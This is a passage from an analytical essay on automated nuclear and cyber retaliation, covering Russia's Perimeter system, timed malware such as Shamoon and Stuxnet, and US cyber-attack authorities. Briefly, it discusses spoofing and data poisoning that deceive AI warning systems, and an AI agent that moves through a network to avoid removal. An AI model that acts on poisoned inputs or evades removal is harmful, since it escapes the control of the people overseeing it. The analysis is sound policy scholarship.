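The lack of data is a more basic difficulty. No country has ever detected a large nuclear missile attack, so a program has no real examples to learn from. Missile tests are a poor substitute, since a test launch is a single missile on an announced route. Operators can count false alarms in peacetime, but nobody can measure the 99% detection rate used in the calculation. A program may score very well on simulated attacks because it has learned how the simulator works.

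Attackers could also deceive the system. Horowitz and colleagues describe "spoofing", in which an attacker feeds a neural network data that causes it to make a confident mistake, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the training examples. At the time of their paper, no known method fully protected against spoofing. An attacker could use such techniques to hide a real attack, and a third country that wanted two rivals to fight could use them to fake one. A long record of good performance would offer little reassurance, because the false data would be unlike anything the system encounters in normal operation.

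Human review does not necessarily solve these problems. Discussing the June 1980 alarms, Podvig (Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, 2023) observes that people do not normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions and so cannot be certain that its assessment is correct. An officer in 1980 could ask whether the radars had seen anything. That question is harder to ask when a program has combined the radar data with other data into a single estimate, and people tend to trust such estimates under pressure. The obvious remedy is to keep at least one source of warning data out of the program and show it to the officers separately.

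Podvig therefore worries more about the start of the chain than about the bunker at its end. At the start, both the United States and Russia assess early-warning data, and Russia also decides whether to send the preliminary command. Both countries have already automated parts of this work.

### Perimeter since 2025

Russia no longer treats Perimeter as a secret. The commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that the system was operational, and Russian politicians now mention it in public disputes. Donald Trump had been demanding a quicker end to the war in Ukraine when Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of the Security Council, warned him on 31 July 2025 to remember how dangerous the "fabled" Dead Hand could be, according to LADbible's *Russia has 'Doomsday' nuclear war response that will obliterate anything it targets*. The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear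 submarines to new positions.

Medvedev's remark shows that a retaliatory system adds little to a threat like his. Perimeter is meant to retaliate for a nuclear attack on Russia, which Trump had not threatened. At most, the remark reminded Americans that a war over Ukraine could become nuclear.

In September 2026 three media organizations published evidence of large construction works at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals that contains a reserve command post called Object 1335. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on more than two million procurement documents. Between 2018 and 2024 the Russian military bought more than 600 kilometres of electric cable and enough steel for three Eiffel Towers for the site. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* adds that at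 least 24 underground chambers appear in the documents. It also reports that a Russian colonel wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023.

The evidence for an upgrade is strong, but "reactivated" is probably the wrong word. Podvig, citing a chronology of the site on a military poster, argues that the command post has operated for years and that Russia never switched the system off. The commentator Alexander Kazakov made the same claim on the Russian news site Vesti, though he has no reason to suggest that Russia's deterrent was ever inactive.

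Experts also disagree about the motive. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control specialist, told the investigators that Russia was probably worried about growing American capabilities, and a Norwegian intelligence lecturer pointed to the American use of bunker-busting bombs in Iran. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, repeated both views. Podvig sees no sign of unusual fear, since any nuclear power needs a command system that can survive an attack. Most of the construction preceded the strikes on Iran, so those strikes cannot have prompted it, but Russian worries about decapitation are much older and could have.

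Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped to modernize the system, has written that it can now retaliate in both "automated" and "automatic" modes. In automated mode, an officer makes the final decision. In automatic mode, once the leadership has activated it, the launch can go ahead without an officer's decision. Podvig replies that the technical ability already existed in the 1980s. Khalin was describing what the equipment can do, and neither he nor anyone else has shown that Russia uses the automatic mode or plans to use it in a crisis.

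In December 2019 a deputy defence minister announced Sirena-M, a new mobile version of the command missile, according to the Bulgarian site Actualno. It uses the Yars intercontinental missile, and the military expected to receive it by 2025. There is no public confirmation that it did.

A change in Russian doctrine may matter more than the new equipment. Since 2020 the published doctrine has allowed nuclear use after "reliable data" on a launch of ballistic missiles against Russia or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep adversaries uncertain, and that actual procedures have probably changed little. But the Soviet system was relatively tolerant of false alarms because it waited for explosions, and Russia would lose that safeguard if it began to act on warning alone.

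## Timed release: deadlines, delayed triggers and expiry dates

A weapon on a timer goes off at a set time, regardless of sensor readings, so it avoids false alarms like those of 1979, 1980 and 1983, one of which occurred when sunlight was mistaken for a missile. But it also goes off if the dispute has ended, unless somebody remembers to stop it and still can.

### Three uses of a clock

Clocks can control weapons in three ways, which differ in what happens when everyone does nothing.

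| Use of the clock | If nobody intervenes | If the owner loses contact with the weapon | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at a set time | The weapon goes off | It still goes off | Code set to run on a chosen morning |
| Fires unless someone resets it (a dead man's switch) | The weapon goes off | It still goes off | A countdown that leaders must restart every day |
| Disarms the weapon when time runs out | The weapon becomes harmless | It still becomes harmless | A sea mine that goes dead after a month |

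Delay, confusion and broken equipment make use more likely under a set firing time or a dead man's switch, but less likely under an expiry date. In the always/never dilemma, the first two mechanisms therefore favour "always", while an expiry date favours "never".

The dead man's switch began as a safety device. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and the brakes come on if the driver lets go. The same kind of switch can be wired to set off a bomb when it is released. The switch can also fail to trigger. In 2003 a driver near Sydney died of a heart attack at the controls, and his body kept the pedal down. Many trains now require the driver to respond to a buzzer every minute or so, which makes the switch work as a countdown.

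A countdown can run out by accident if a reset fails to arrive. Suppose that leaders must send a reset every day, and that an ordinary fault stops it from arriving on 1 day in 10,000. The chance of at least one missed reset is then about 3.6% a year, or about 31% over ten years. If the clock is a dead man's switch, the first missed reset releases the weapon. To keep false triggers below the 0.1% a year allowed in the earlier example of automated retaliation, resets would have to fail on no more than about 1 day in 365,000. If the clock is an expiry date, the same fault leaves the state without a working weapon until somebody renews it, which is a nuisance in peacetime but could be serious in a war.

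Waiting for several missed resets reduces the risk of a false trigger. If the switch acts only after three in a row and the faults are independent, a false trigger becomes extremely unlikely. But a flood or a damaged cable can easily block a signal for three days, and waiting also delays any real retaliation. Perimeter looked for nuclear explosions as well as checking for a live link, whereas a bare countdown has no second condition.

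### Malware that acts at a set time

In August 2012 a program called Shamoon wiped about 35,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of Saudi Aramco and RasGas*. The security company Kaspersky found a date and time in Shamoon's code, 15 August 2012 at 08:08 UTC. TahawulTech reported that this was exactly when a group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the destruction had begun, 11:08 a.m. in Saudi Arabia. Despite this match, Kaspersky's *Shamoon The Wiper* did not definitively blame Shamoon for the Aramco attack.

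The group said it was retaliating for crimes by the Saudi ruling family, but it had not used the timer to threaten anyone. Its statement, quoted in l33tdawg's *Kill timer found in Shamoon malware* (2012), appeared on the day of the attack and described the destruction as already under way. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Shamoon (2012)* notes that American intelligence officials thought Iran was responsible but offered no specific evidence. It also reports that a company insider released the program. A timer would suit an insider, who could be elsewhere when the damage started.

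eWeek's *Researchers Say Shamoon Possibly Linked to Attack on Saudi Oil Company* explains that Shamoon compared dates incorrectly, so in February 2013 it would have treated August 2012 as still in the future. The mistake did not matter for an attack planned for a single day, but it could have prevented a weapon meant to wait for months or years from working.

When Shamoon returned in 2016, the attackers set it to act after most staff had left for the weekend. Researchers at the security company Symantec thought the timing was meant to reduce the chance of discovery (Paganini, 2016, *The dreaded Shamoon Wiper is back in a new attack*).

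In Ukraine the clock served mainly to coordinate several programs. On 8 April 2022, six weeks into the full-scale Russian invasion, attackers tried to cut the power in one region with malware known as Industroyer2. ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022), by a security company that helped with the investigation, attributes the attack to Sandworm, a group that the United States has linked to Russian military intelligence. The attackers had built the main program by 23 March, but one of them scheduled it only 68 minutes before it was due to run:

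- 14:58 UTC: programs that erase data started to run on some of the energy company's computers.
- 15:02: an attacker scheduled the attack on the power supply.
- 16:10: the attack on the power supply was due to begin.
- 16:20: another erasing program was due to run on the same machine.

ESET believes that the erasing programs were meant to slow the recovery and keep the company's operators from regaining control, and that the last one was probably meant to remove evidence. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* reports that Ukrainian officials said defenders had prevented any outage, but that leaked government documents described a temporary shutdown of nine substations.

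### Code that acted when its author lost his account

Davis Lu, a software developer at a company in Ohio, began sabotaging his employer's systems after a 2018 reorganization reduced his responsibilities. He added code that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account in Active Directory, its list of accounts. The code's name was short for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory". It took effect on 9 September 2019 and affected thousands of users worldwide. A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and in August a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

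Justice Department accounts differ slightly on what happened that day. *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network* says the company placed Lu on leave and asked for his laptop. *Chinese National Sentenced to Prison for Deploying Destructive Computer Code*, from the prosecutors in Ohio, says the company dismissed him and disabled his credentials.

Lu's code was a dead man's switch, but it belongs under automatic release because it checked the state of an account instead of counting down. It could not detect why the account was disabled, so it would have locked out the same thousands of people if an administrator had disabled the account by mistake.

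The motive seems to have been revenge, and neither official account mentions a warning to the company. A warning might have made the company hesitate to dismiss him, but it would also have given the company a reason to call the police and search for the code.

There is no sign that the people behind Shamoon or Industroyer2 announced their timers as a deterrent. Doing so would have warned their targets. Little has been written about using timers this way, and no detailed public proposal to do so with an AI-enabled weapon seems to exist. The debate about AI and deterrence has concentrated on machines that react to sensors, as in Lowther and McGiffin's American "dead hand" and Schwartz and Horowitz's Estonian scenario.

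### A threat with 72 hours to run

There is no real case to draw on, so this example is invented to show the difficulties. A state announces that implants in a rival's power grid will activate in 72 hours unless it cancels them. It will cancel them if the rival withdraws its troops from a disputed island. This is compellence, because the rival must act before the deadline.

Let D be the cost of the damage to the target and c the cost of withdrawing. Let s be the chance that the implants still work when the deadline arrives. If they do work, k is the chance that the issuer lets them act after the target has refused, and f is the chance that they act even though the target has complied. Refusing has an expected cost of skD. Complying costs c + sfD. The target therefore does better to comply when

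s(k − f) > c / D

The strength of the threat depends on the gap between k and f, so the issuer must make an attack more certain after a refusal than after compliance, not just more certain overall. In the table, which uses invented numbers, D is 10 and c is 3, so the left side has to exceed 0.3.

| Arrangement | s | k | f | s(k − f) | Does the target comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum, issuer must order the attack | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.36 | Yes |
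| Timer, reliable cancellation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Timer, unreliable cancellation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.27 | No |
| Timer, target's search halves the chance that the implants work | 0.45 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.27 | No |
| Timer that nobody can cancel | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

As with an automated system that has an off switch, the timer helps the issuer because disagreement among its leaders no longer prevents the attack. This is why k is higher in the second row than in the first. k stays below 1 because the target knows that the issuer's leaders can still lose their nerve in the last hour.

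Making the attack impossible to cancel would solve that problem, but the threat would then give the target no reason to withdraw, because the implants would act either way.

**If someone cuts the cancelling channel**, the implants act even though neither government wants them to. The target may well cut it itself, because disconnecting the power grid from outside networks is a sensible response to the announcement and could also block the cancellation. The target would then be attacked after complying, and would probably conclude that the issuer had cheated. Even with an open channel, the code has to handle the message correctly. Kaspersky found that Shamoon could accept two commands from its operators. The one that changed the time of the attack worked, but a programming error disabled the other.

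The issuer could instead design the implants to act only if they receive a final confirmation. Cutting the channel would then not set them off, but the target could defeat the threat by unplugging a cable.

**If the target complies late**, a timer leaves much less room for delay than a person would. Suppose the issuer needs six hours to confirm that the troops have left and two more to cancel every implant. The target must then withdraw by hour 64, and withdrawing in good faith at hour 70 is too late. The issuer could publish the earlier deadline, or postpone the attack when it sees the target loading ships. But each postponement makes the next deadline less believable and requires the same working channel as a cancellation. Once the implants have acted, the target also loses its main reason to leave the island.

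**If the target finds and removes the code**, the threat is empty. Cyber weapons don't last long once the other side knows about them. Announcing the implants prompts the target to look for them and gives it three days to do so, whereas the attackers in Ukraine allowed 68 minutes between scheduling the attack and carrying it out. Some of the threat remains even after a search, because a target that finds four implants may be unable to show that there was no fifth. An AI agent that could move through the network to avoid removal would preserve more of the threat, but it might also be harder to reach with a cancellation, so f could rise along with s.

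The issuer may not know that the code is gone. When nothing happens at hour 72, its leaders must either accept the humiliation or attack by other means, which is a worse decision than the one they chose the timer partly to avoid.

**The target may strike before the deadline** because it knows when the attack will come and may prefer to fight while its electricity still works. Whether an early strike makes sense depends on what it can hit. Destroying the computers that control the implants will not help if the implants already contain the date. Killing the issuer's leaders would remove the only people able to cancel the attack, so the target has a reason to spare them as long as it believes they might cancel. If it stops believing that, it has less to lose by killing them. Even a limited strike could accidentally damage the channel used to cancel the attack.

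An ordinary ultimatum is easier to doubt, but leaders can look at what has happened since they issued it before they give the order to attack. They can wait an hour for ships that are already leaving, and a lost message won't by itself make them attack a country that has complied. In the table, the timer beats the ultimatum only while it raises k by more than it raises f. To guarantee this, a government would need a cancelling channel that works in a crisis, inside an adversary's network, while the adversary is trying to block it. That would be hard to achieve, so an ultimatum looks better in most cases.

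### Weapons that expire

Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, had an expiry date. One of the first things it did when it ran was check the date, and after 24 June 2012 it no longer copied itself to USB sticks. Defense One's *Stuxnet's kill switch seen as unusual feature* (2012) quotes Liam O Murchu of Symantec on how this worked.

McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues found in *Stuxnet 0.5* that an earlier version was set to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The first known copies of its successor had gone out eleven days before, on 23 June, according to Kaspersky's *The Day The Stuxnet Died*. Nobody outside the project can confirm the motive, but the overlap suggests that the makers used expiry dates at least partly to retire old versions. Kaspersky thinks they probably planned to retire or replace the later version by June 2012 too. One of its researchers, Roel Schouwenberg,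 called that date "the end date of the mission", as Lemos reported for eWeek.

Stuxnet's end date applied to its copying, not to the damage it did. Eric Byres, an industrial security specialist, told TechNewsWorld that Stuxnet was "neutered, rather than dead", because it would go on damaging any centrifuges it had already reached. He added that antivirus companies had practically stopped its spread within a month of its discovery, long before the end date. This kind of expiry date protects bystanders who have not yet been infected, but not the victim.

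The early version also stopped contacting its makers' servers on 11 January 2009, almost six months before it was due to stop spreading. Infected machines could still pass updates to one another, so the makers may have kept some influence over it. But during those months the program could still spread, with less supervision than before.

International law has required the reverse of some sea mines for more than a century. The *Hague Convention VIII relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines* (1907) ties the time limit to the owner's control:

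- A mine without an anchor must become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it.
- An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose.
- States must do their utmost to make anchored mines harmless "within a limited time", and to warn shipping of the danger zones if they stop watching them.
- When the war ends, each state must do its utmost to remove the mines it laid.

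The principle would be easy to apply to implants. An implant that could not reach its owner for a fixed period would shut down instead of acting, so a lost connection would end the danger.

The convention is a weaker legal precedent than it looks. It applies only if every state in the war is a party, and it covers mines that explode on contact. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a legal article on the treaty's history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907 and effectively leaves out modern influence mines, which detect a passing ship without touching it. The article still finds that the convention has influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through accepted practice. The convention also showed that states can agree to limit how long an automatic weapon stays dangerous, even when they are unwilling to ban it.

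An enemy who knows when a weapon expires can wait and attack afterwards. The owner can keep the date secret or renew the weapon at intervals, but leaders killed in an attack cannot renew it, so an expiring weapon is a poor safeguard against decapitation. Expiry is better suited to measures meant for a single crisis. It would also be useful for paper orders. The Furtherance instructions of 1964 might not have stayed in force so long after American policy changed if they had lapsed each year unless the president signed them again.

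Recent events in the Strait of Hormuz show what happens when weapons lack a dependable expiry date. *Iran's Hormuz trap* (Hilotin, 2026) summarizes American media reports that Iran had laid at least a dozen mines there by 23 March 2026. One of the reported types uses magnetic and acoustic sensors, so the Hague rules would hardly cover it. The mines remained after a truce. Safehouse Briefing's *A Peace Treaty Won’t Clear the Strait of Hormuz* cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials expected clearing them to take up to six months. On 25 August President Trump said that no mines were left in the strait's international waters, as reported in MarineLink's *Trump* (2026). Oil shipments were then about a quarter of their pre-war level, but the mines cannot explain all of the fall because other attacks on ships were continuing.

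In November, Iran's Revolutionary Guards were still claiming almost daily that ships had hit mines. *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip* (Stickings and Watkins, 2026) reports that naval experts doubted the claims. Mines that switch themselves off would have made the strait safer, but a ship's captain cannot tell whether a mine has expired. To reassure shipping, the mines' owner would have to publish the expiry date and persuade others that the mechanism works. Iran had little reason to do either while the fear of mines was useful to it.

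## Automatic and delegated retaliation with cyber weapons

Fear of decapitation is the main reason to arrange nuclear retaliation in advance, but a cyber attack normally leaves the government alive and in contact with its forces, so leaders can take their time. Feaver and Geers note that Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet. After North Korea attacked Sony Pictures in 2014, President Obama said the United States would respond at a place and time it chose. An attack on the command system would be an exception, as in the war game of Schneider and colleagues. Otherwise, the case for granting advance authority to use cyber weapons must rest on reasons other than decapitation.

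### Speed, surprise and specialization

Feaver and Geers base the case for delegating cyber retaliation in advance on the speed and surprise of cyber attacks and the specialist knowledge they demand. An attack may take years to plan, but once it starts, the damage is often done before a commander has collected any evidence. The most advanced attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about, so defenders cannot prepare for the particular method. Political leaders rarely understand the technology well enough to direct a response during an attack, so they may do better to write guidance beforehand about the results they want.

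Cyber attacks differ from nuclear attacks in two ways that weaken the case for advance authority to retaliate. Radar can show where a missile came from, but most investigations of cyber attacks end at a hacked and abandoned computer. Cyber attacks also do less damage, often only temporary, so a country can survive a late reply. The "always" side of the always/never dilemma therefore matters much less than it did for Eisenhower. Feaver and Geers conclude that cyber attacks do not pose the dilemma, but that goes too far, since an unauthorized attack on another country's power grid would be a serious failure of "never".

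Leaders would also have to delegate authority to use cyber weapons further down the chain of command, to the people who watch the networks. Their instructions would probably have to be looser, because nobody can foresee every type of attack. Eisenhower tried to avoid both low-level delegation and loose instructions with nuclear weapons.

### Blocking an attack without knowing who sent it

Feaver and Geers therefore favour advance authority for defence and are much more cautious about counterattack. A defender can isolate malicious code without knowing who wrote it. In 2008 the American military found such code on unclassified and classified systems of Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency, perhaps a Russian one, but could not be certain. The code had arrived on a USB flash drive, so the Pentagon banned flash drives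 worldwide, which made sense whoever was responsible.

The proposal permits stronger measures against more dangerous attacks. A defender can discard a flood of junk traffic. If someone is manipulating critical infrastructure, Cyber Command, the military headquarters for cyber operations, might stop only the malicious process on the attacking computer. If that is impossible, it might shut down the whole computer or, in an extreme case, physically destroy it. Before any significant retaliation, the government would have to firmly establish who carried out the attack.

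Cyber attacks have become very fast. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware took down a large Ukrainian bank's network in about 45 seconds, according to the journalist Andy Greenberg. The security company CrowdStrike reported that criminal intruders in 2024 needed 48 minutes on average to move from the first computer they entered to another, and 51 seconds in the fastest case. *A Smarter Approach to Cyber Attack Authorities* (Carvelli, 2018) put the time needed to approve a cyber attack by the United States at hours to days. No head of government can make a useful decision in 51 seconds, so local staff or software must have the authority to disconnect a machine.

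The need for speed is a much weaker reason for automatic counterattack than for automatic blocking. Once an intruder has spread through a network, striking the computer the attack came from does not remove the code already inside. The programs in the Industroyer2 attack in Ukraine ran on timers and needed no further order. A counterattack can interrupt an attack that depends on a live connection, but the defender can often cut that connection at its own end. The case for automatic blocking has therefore grown stronger since Feaver and Geers wrote, while their doubts about counterattack still apply.

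Automatic blocking can also go wrong. A false alarm might disconnect a hospital or a power station's control room. But the harm falls mainly on the defender's own side, and the defender can reconnect the affected systems without persuading a foreign government that the disconnection was a mistake.

### MonsterMind

In August 2014 *Wired* published James Bamford's interview with Edward Snowden, who had leaked documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service. Snowden described an NSA programme called MonsterMind, then in development, that would detect foreign attacks from patterns in internet traffic and block them. He said it would also be able to counterattack without human involvement. Snowden is the main source for the public account, and it is not known whether the agency ever deployed a counterattack function.

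Snowden objected that the system might strike an innocent third party, such as a hospital whose server the attacker had taken over, because attackers often route their traffic through computers in other countries. He also objected that the system would have to examine practically all private communications entering the United States from abroad, which he considered unconstitutional. This privacy problem would remain even if the system only blocked attacks and never struck back.

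A counterattack rule would also let outsiders trigger the weapon. Someone who wanted the United States to attack Russia could route traffic through Russian computers to set off a counterattack. If Russia had a similar system, the two might exchange attacks before either government noticed. A state could not defend a secret system such as MonsterMind by arguing that guaranteed retaliation discourages attacks, because attackers would not know the system existed.

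### Retaliating against the wrong state

In early 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. The timing led officials to suspect Iraq, although the intruders had not tried to implicate it. Investigators eventually found that the intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had been helping them.

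In a false flag operation, the attacker plants evidence that points to someone else. Malware disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of it imitated the work of North Korean hackers. The United States and Britain later attributed the attack to Russian military intelligence. A system that retaliated against whoever had used similar code before might have struck North Korea.

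Evidence planted to mislead a cyber defence is a harder problem than the false alarms in nuclear warning systems. Sunlight on a cloud triggered a false alarm in Soviet satellites by chance, whereas an attacker can study a cyber defence and choose the evidence it will find. Automatic retaliation also gives the attacker more to gain, because a successful deception damages both the country attacked and the country wrongly blamed.

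The best reply is that governments also use evidence other than code to identify an attacker. Feaver and Geers expect the attacker's identity to be clear in a real cyber war because there will be circumstantial evidence. If a power cut coincides with an invasion, for example, the invader probably caused it. Investigators have also become better at attribution, and American prosecutors charged individual Russian officers over the Olympic attack, though only in October 2020, more than two and a half years later. Better attribution makes deliberate retaliation more credible, but it helps an automatic system only if the evidence is available and reliable within seconds.

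### Threats that the owner cannot show

A state that reveals how it would shut down an enemy's power grid lets the enemy repair the flaw it would exploit, as Lindsay pointed out, but if it gives no details, the enemy may not believe the threat. With automation, the state must prove not only that it has access to the grid but also that a machine will use that access without human approval, which is also hard to prove.

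A state may still acquire a reputation from past operations. After Stuxnet, few governments would dismiss an American claim to be able to sabotage industrial equipment. A state can also describe its past operations without revealing how it would attack in the future. Washington has become more open about its cyber operations, and Nextgov's *US lists offensive cyberattacks in counterterrorism strategy* (2026) mentions public acknowledgements of those connected with military activity.

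This is a good reply to the claim that cyber weapons cannot deter at all. It helps automatic retaliation less, because a state's reputation is evidence of its skill but only weak evidence that it has access to a particular network today or has connected that access to a trigger. A government that receives a vague threat can also improve its defences generally, even if it never finds the particular flaw the weapon exploits.

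### Access that decays

Access to an enemy's computer depends partly on what the enemy does, unlike a missile, which its owner can maintain in a silo for decades. According to Breaking Defense's *SASC advances provision to allow contractor cyber operations* (2026), operators may need months or years to get in, after which they must map the network, prepare a tool for the attack and keep their access hidden. The order to attack may come years later or never. Meanwhile, the target installs updates and replaces machines, usually without knowing that this can cut off the attacker's access.

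Suppose a state has a 5% chance of losing its access each month. Its chance of still having access would be about 54% after one year and 29% after two. During the second year, automatic retaliation would become more likely to fail than to succeed, even if the trigger worked perfectly.

The state can keep several ways into the target's systems. With three independent ones, the chance that at least one survives a year rises to about 90%. But they may not be independent, since the target could close all three by replacing its equipment once. The state can also pay people to renew its access continually, which is expensive at scale. Herbert Lin, a researcher at Stanford, told Breaking Defense that the obvious solution is to penetrate everything a president might want to attack, and that Cyber Command clearly could not do this alone.

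Serious retaliation also needs preparation for each target. Feaver and Geers observe that an aggressive counterattack requires so much human planning that authorizing it in advance might not save much time. An automatic system without access already in place could still overload a website, but that would do little to deter a government willing to attack a power grid.

### Hospitals and third countries

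Civilian and military networks use much of the same equipment and software. In May 2017 the WannaCry malware, which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea, disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, although there is no sign that anyone aimed it at them. NotPetya, released the next month through Ukrainian accounting software, spread to companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk. Feaver and Geers warn that a cyber attack that disrupts public health and safety sites could lead to war crimes charges, even if it was in self-defence.

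Careful design can greatly reduce this danger. Stuxnet infected computers in many countries, but it sabotaged only equipment with a very specific configuration, and no comparable physical damage outside Iran has come to light. Carvelli, who uses Stuxnet as a warning, therefore overstates the case in claiming that it did irreversible damage to industrial control systems around the world. However, Stuxnet's makers knew their target in detail. A counterattack launched within seconds at an unfamiliar computer would lack that preparation, and the original attacker might have chosen that computer because it belonged to a hospital.

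### Nitro Zeus, Volt Typhoon and the meaning of an implant

A state can compensate for decaying access by placing more implants before a war, but a government that finds one may think a war is coming. Feaver and Geers write that the victim must treat even cyber espionage as a precursor to cyber war, especially at a sensitive military location, although the attack may never come.

American experts disagree about how provocative this is. Lin compares an implant to a North Korean tunnel under the border with South Korea that no troops have yet used. Kurt Sanger, a former deputy general counsel of Cyber Command, told Breaking Defense that gaining access is more like unlocking a door without permission, which could count as a minor trespass, though he accepts that it goes a step beyond intelligence gathering. The better comparison depends on which system contains the implant. An implant in a ministry's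 email is probably there to read the email, whereas one in a water company's control system is harder to explain as intelligence gathering.

**Nitro Zeus** was an American plan for a cyber attack on Iran. The New York Times reported in 2016 that it would have disabled Iran's air defences, communications and crucial parts of its power grid if the dispute over the nuclear programme had led to war. According to the newspaper, the United States placed implants in Iranian networks as part of its preparations, and shelved the plan after the 2015 nuclear agreement.

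Officials described the plan as a contingency for a conflict, so its purpose is fairly clear. Outsiders do not know how much of the access would have worked, or whether Iran had found any of it. Nothing in the public accounts suggests a timer or an automatic trigger. The plan also does not seem to have been meant as a deterrent, because Iran was not supposed to know about it.

**Volt Typhoon** is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that it linked to the Chinese state in May 2023. In February 2024, American agencies reported that the group had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organizations and kept access to some of them for at least five years. Access can therefore last for years, at least when the victim is not looking for intruders.

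The agencies judged with high confidence that the group was preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a future crisis, because its targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage. China denies responsibility. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had made ambiguous remarks at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024, which the Americans present took as an indirect admission and a warning over Taiwan. If they were right, Beijing was using the discovery of its implants to deter American intervention.

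But the implants might also be meant to slow an American deployment once a war has begun, in which case China would have preferred to keep them hidden. They could serve both purposes. It is not publicly known who could order their use, or whether China has authorized anyone in advance to use them. The United States responded by exposing the intrusions and helping victims remove them, which shows that finding implants need not lead to war. The response might be less restrained if implants were found during a crisis over Taiwan.

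Automatic cyber retaliation is most dangerous around networks that also serve nuclear forces, because a counterattack that reached one by accident could look like the first move of a nuclear war. Russia's nuclear doctrine allows for nuclear use in response to attacks on critical sites whose disruption would undermine a nuclear response. SecDev's *Outsourcing Cyber War* reports a wide consensus among Russian experts that this clause covers cyber attacks. The paper presents the clause as part of the 2024 revision, but it was already in the 2020 text.

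### Who may order an American cyber attack

A directive that President Obama signed in 2012, which leaked the next year, required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. Carvelli describes a chain in which a commander asked the president or the secretary of defense for permission, and the authorization then passed through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Strategic Command to Cyber Command. This description was already out of date when the article appeared in late 2018, because Cyber Command had become independent of Strategic Command in May and President Trump had replaced Obama's directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in August.

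NSPM-13 gave the Defense Department and Cyber Command authority to start operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering “Unprecedented” Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*. The State Department and others objected that the military could now act without considering diplomacy. Under President Biden, agencies reportedly agreed to give the State Department more say over when to warn third countries that American operators were about to enter their networks, according to the same article.

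Nextgov's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported in December 2025 that the government planned to re-examine NSPM-13. The document is classified, so outsiders cannot tell exactly how much authority it delegates or whether its rules have changed. In the defence act for 2026, Congress restricted changes to the Cyber Command commander's authorities unless specific conditions are met, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*.

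The newest measures concern private companies. Contractors already supply tools for hacking adversaries, but only uniformed personnel may operate them (Institute for Security and Technology, *Contractors at the Keyboard?*, 2026). The table compares the main steps since 2012.

| Measure | Status | Who decides? | What does it allow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's directive, 2012 | Replaced in 2018 | The president, for operations with significant consequences | Military and intelligence operations |
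| NSPM-13, 2018 | Classified; review planned in late 2025 | The Defense Department and Cyber Command, for some operations | Military operations without prior White House approval |
| Senate pilot programme, 2026 | Proposed in the annual defence bill | Cyber Command | Contractors gain access to foreign systems but do not attack them |
| Presidential memorandum, August 2026 | Signed | Two officials, from the Justice and Homeland Security departments | Surveillance and attacks against foreign criminal groups, with vetted companies taking part |

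Supporters of the Senate proposal want contractors to maintain access day to day, which would ease the problem of decay. Gary Brown, formerly Cyber Command's senior lawyer, warned in Breaking Defense that companies working from their own equipment could become legitimate military targets.

The August memorandum, the White House's *EXPANDING CAPABILITIES TO COMBAT TRANSNATIONAL CYBER-ENABLED CRIME* (2026), delegates less than its reception suggested. It requires the two officials to review every operation and approve it in writing before a company acts. They may not approve anything likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law. A company that discovers it is exceeding its instructions must stop and report it. Mondaq's *Navigating The New Presidential Memorandum On Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026) concludes that companies still have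 no right to "hack back" at attackers on their own initiative. In *Presidential Memorandum Authorizes Vetted Private Companies to Conduct Offensive Cyber Operations* (2026), Mayer Brown doubts that companies will carry out the operations themselves, because one clause refers to operations by the two departments' personnel.

The memorandum's attribution rule is more troubling because it treats a foreign criminal group as independent of any government unless clear intelligence shows a connection. Some states use private hackers because the connection is hard to prove, so an operation against supposed criminals could hit people working for a foreign intelligence service. After the signing, *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reported warnings about attribution and escalation.

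The officials had 60 days, until 11 October 2026, to write detailed procedures. The memorandum also encourages using automation to streamline the programme. If software prepares the case for each target and the officials sign dozens a day, their written approval could become a formality, although the rules do not require this.

A bill introduced in 2025 would delegate far more, letting the president license companies to act against cybercriminals through letters of marque, which governments once gave to privateers. SecDev notes that the bill's wording covers foreign governments and sets no limit on the number of licences. Even if these companies acted lawfully under American law, a foreign state might not distinguish them from the American military. Mondaq's *License To Hack?* (2026) finds that the August memorandum already leaves participants without protection against civil claims for collateral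 damage.

### Pre-approved attacks or central control

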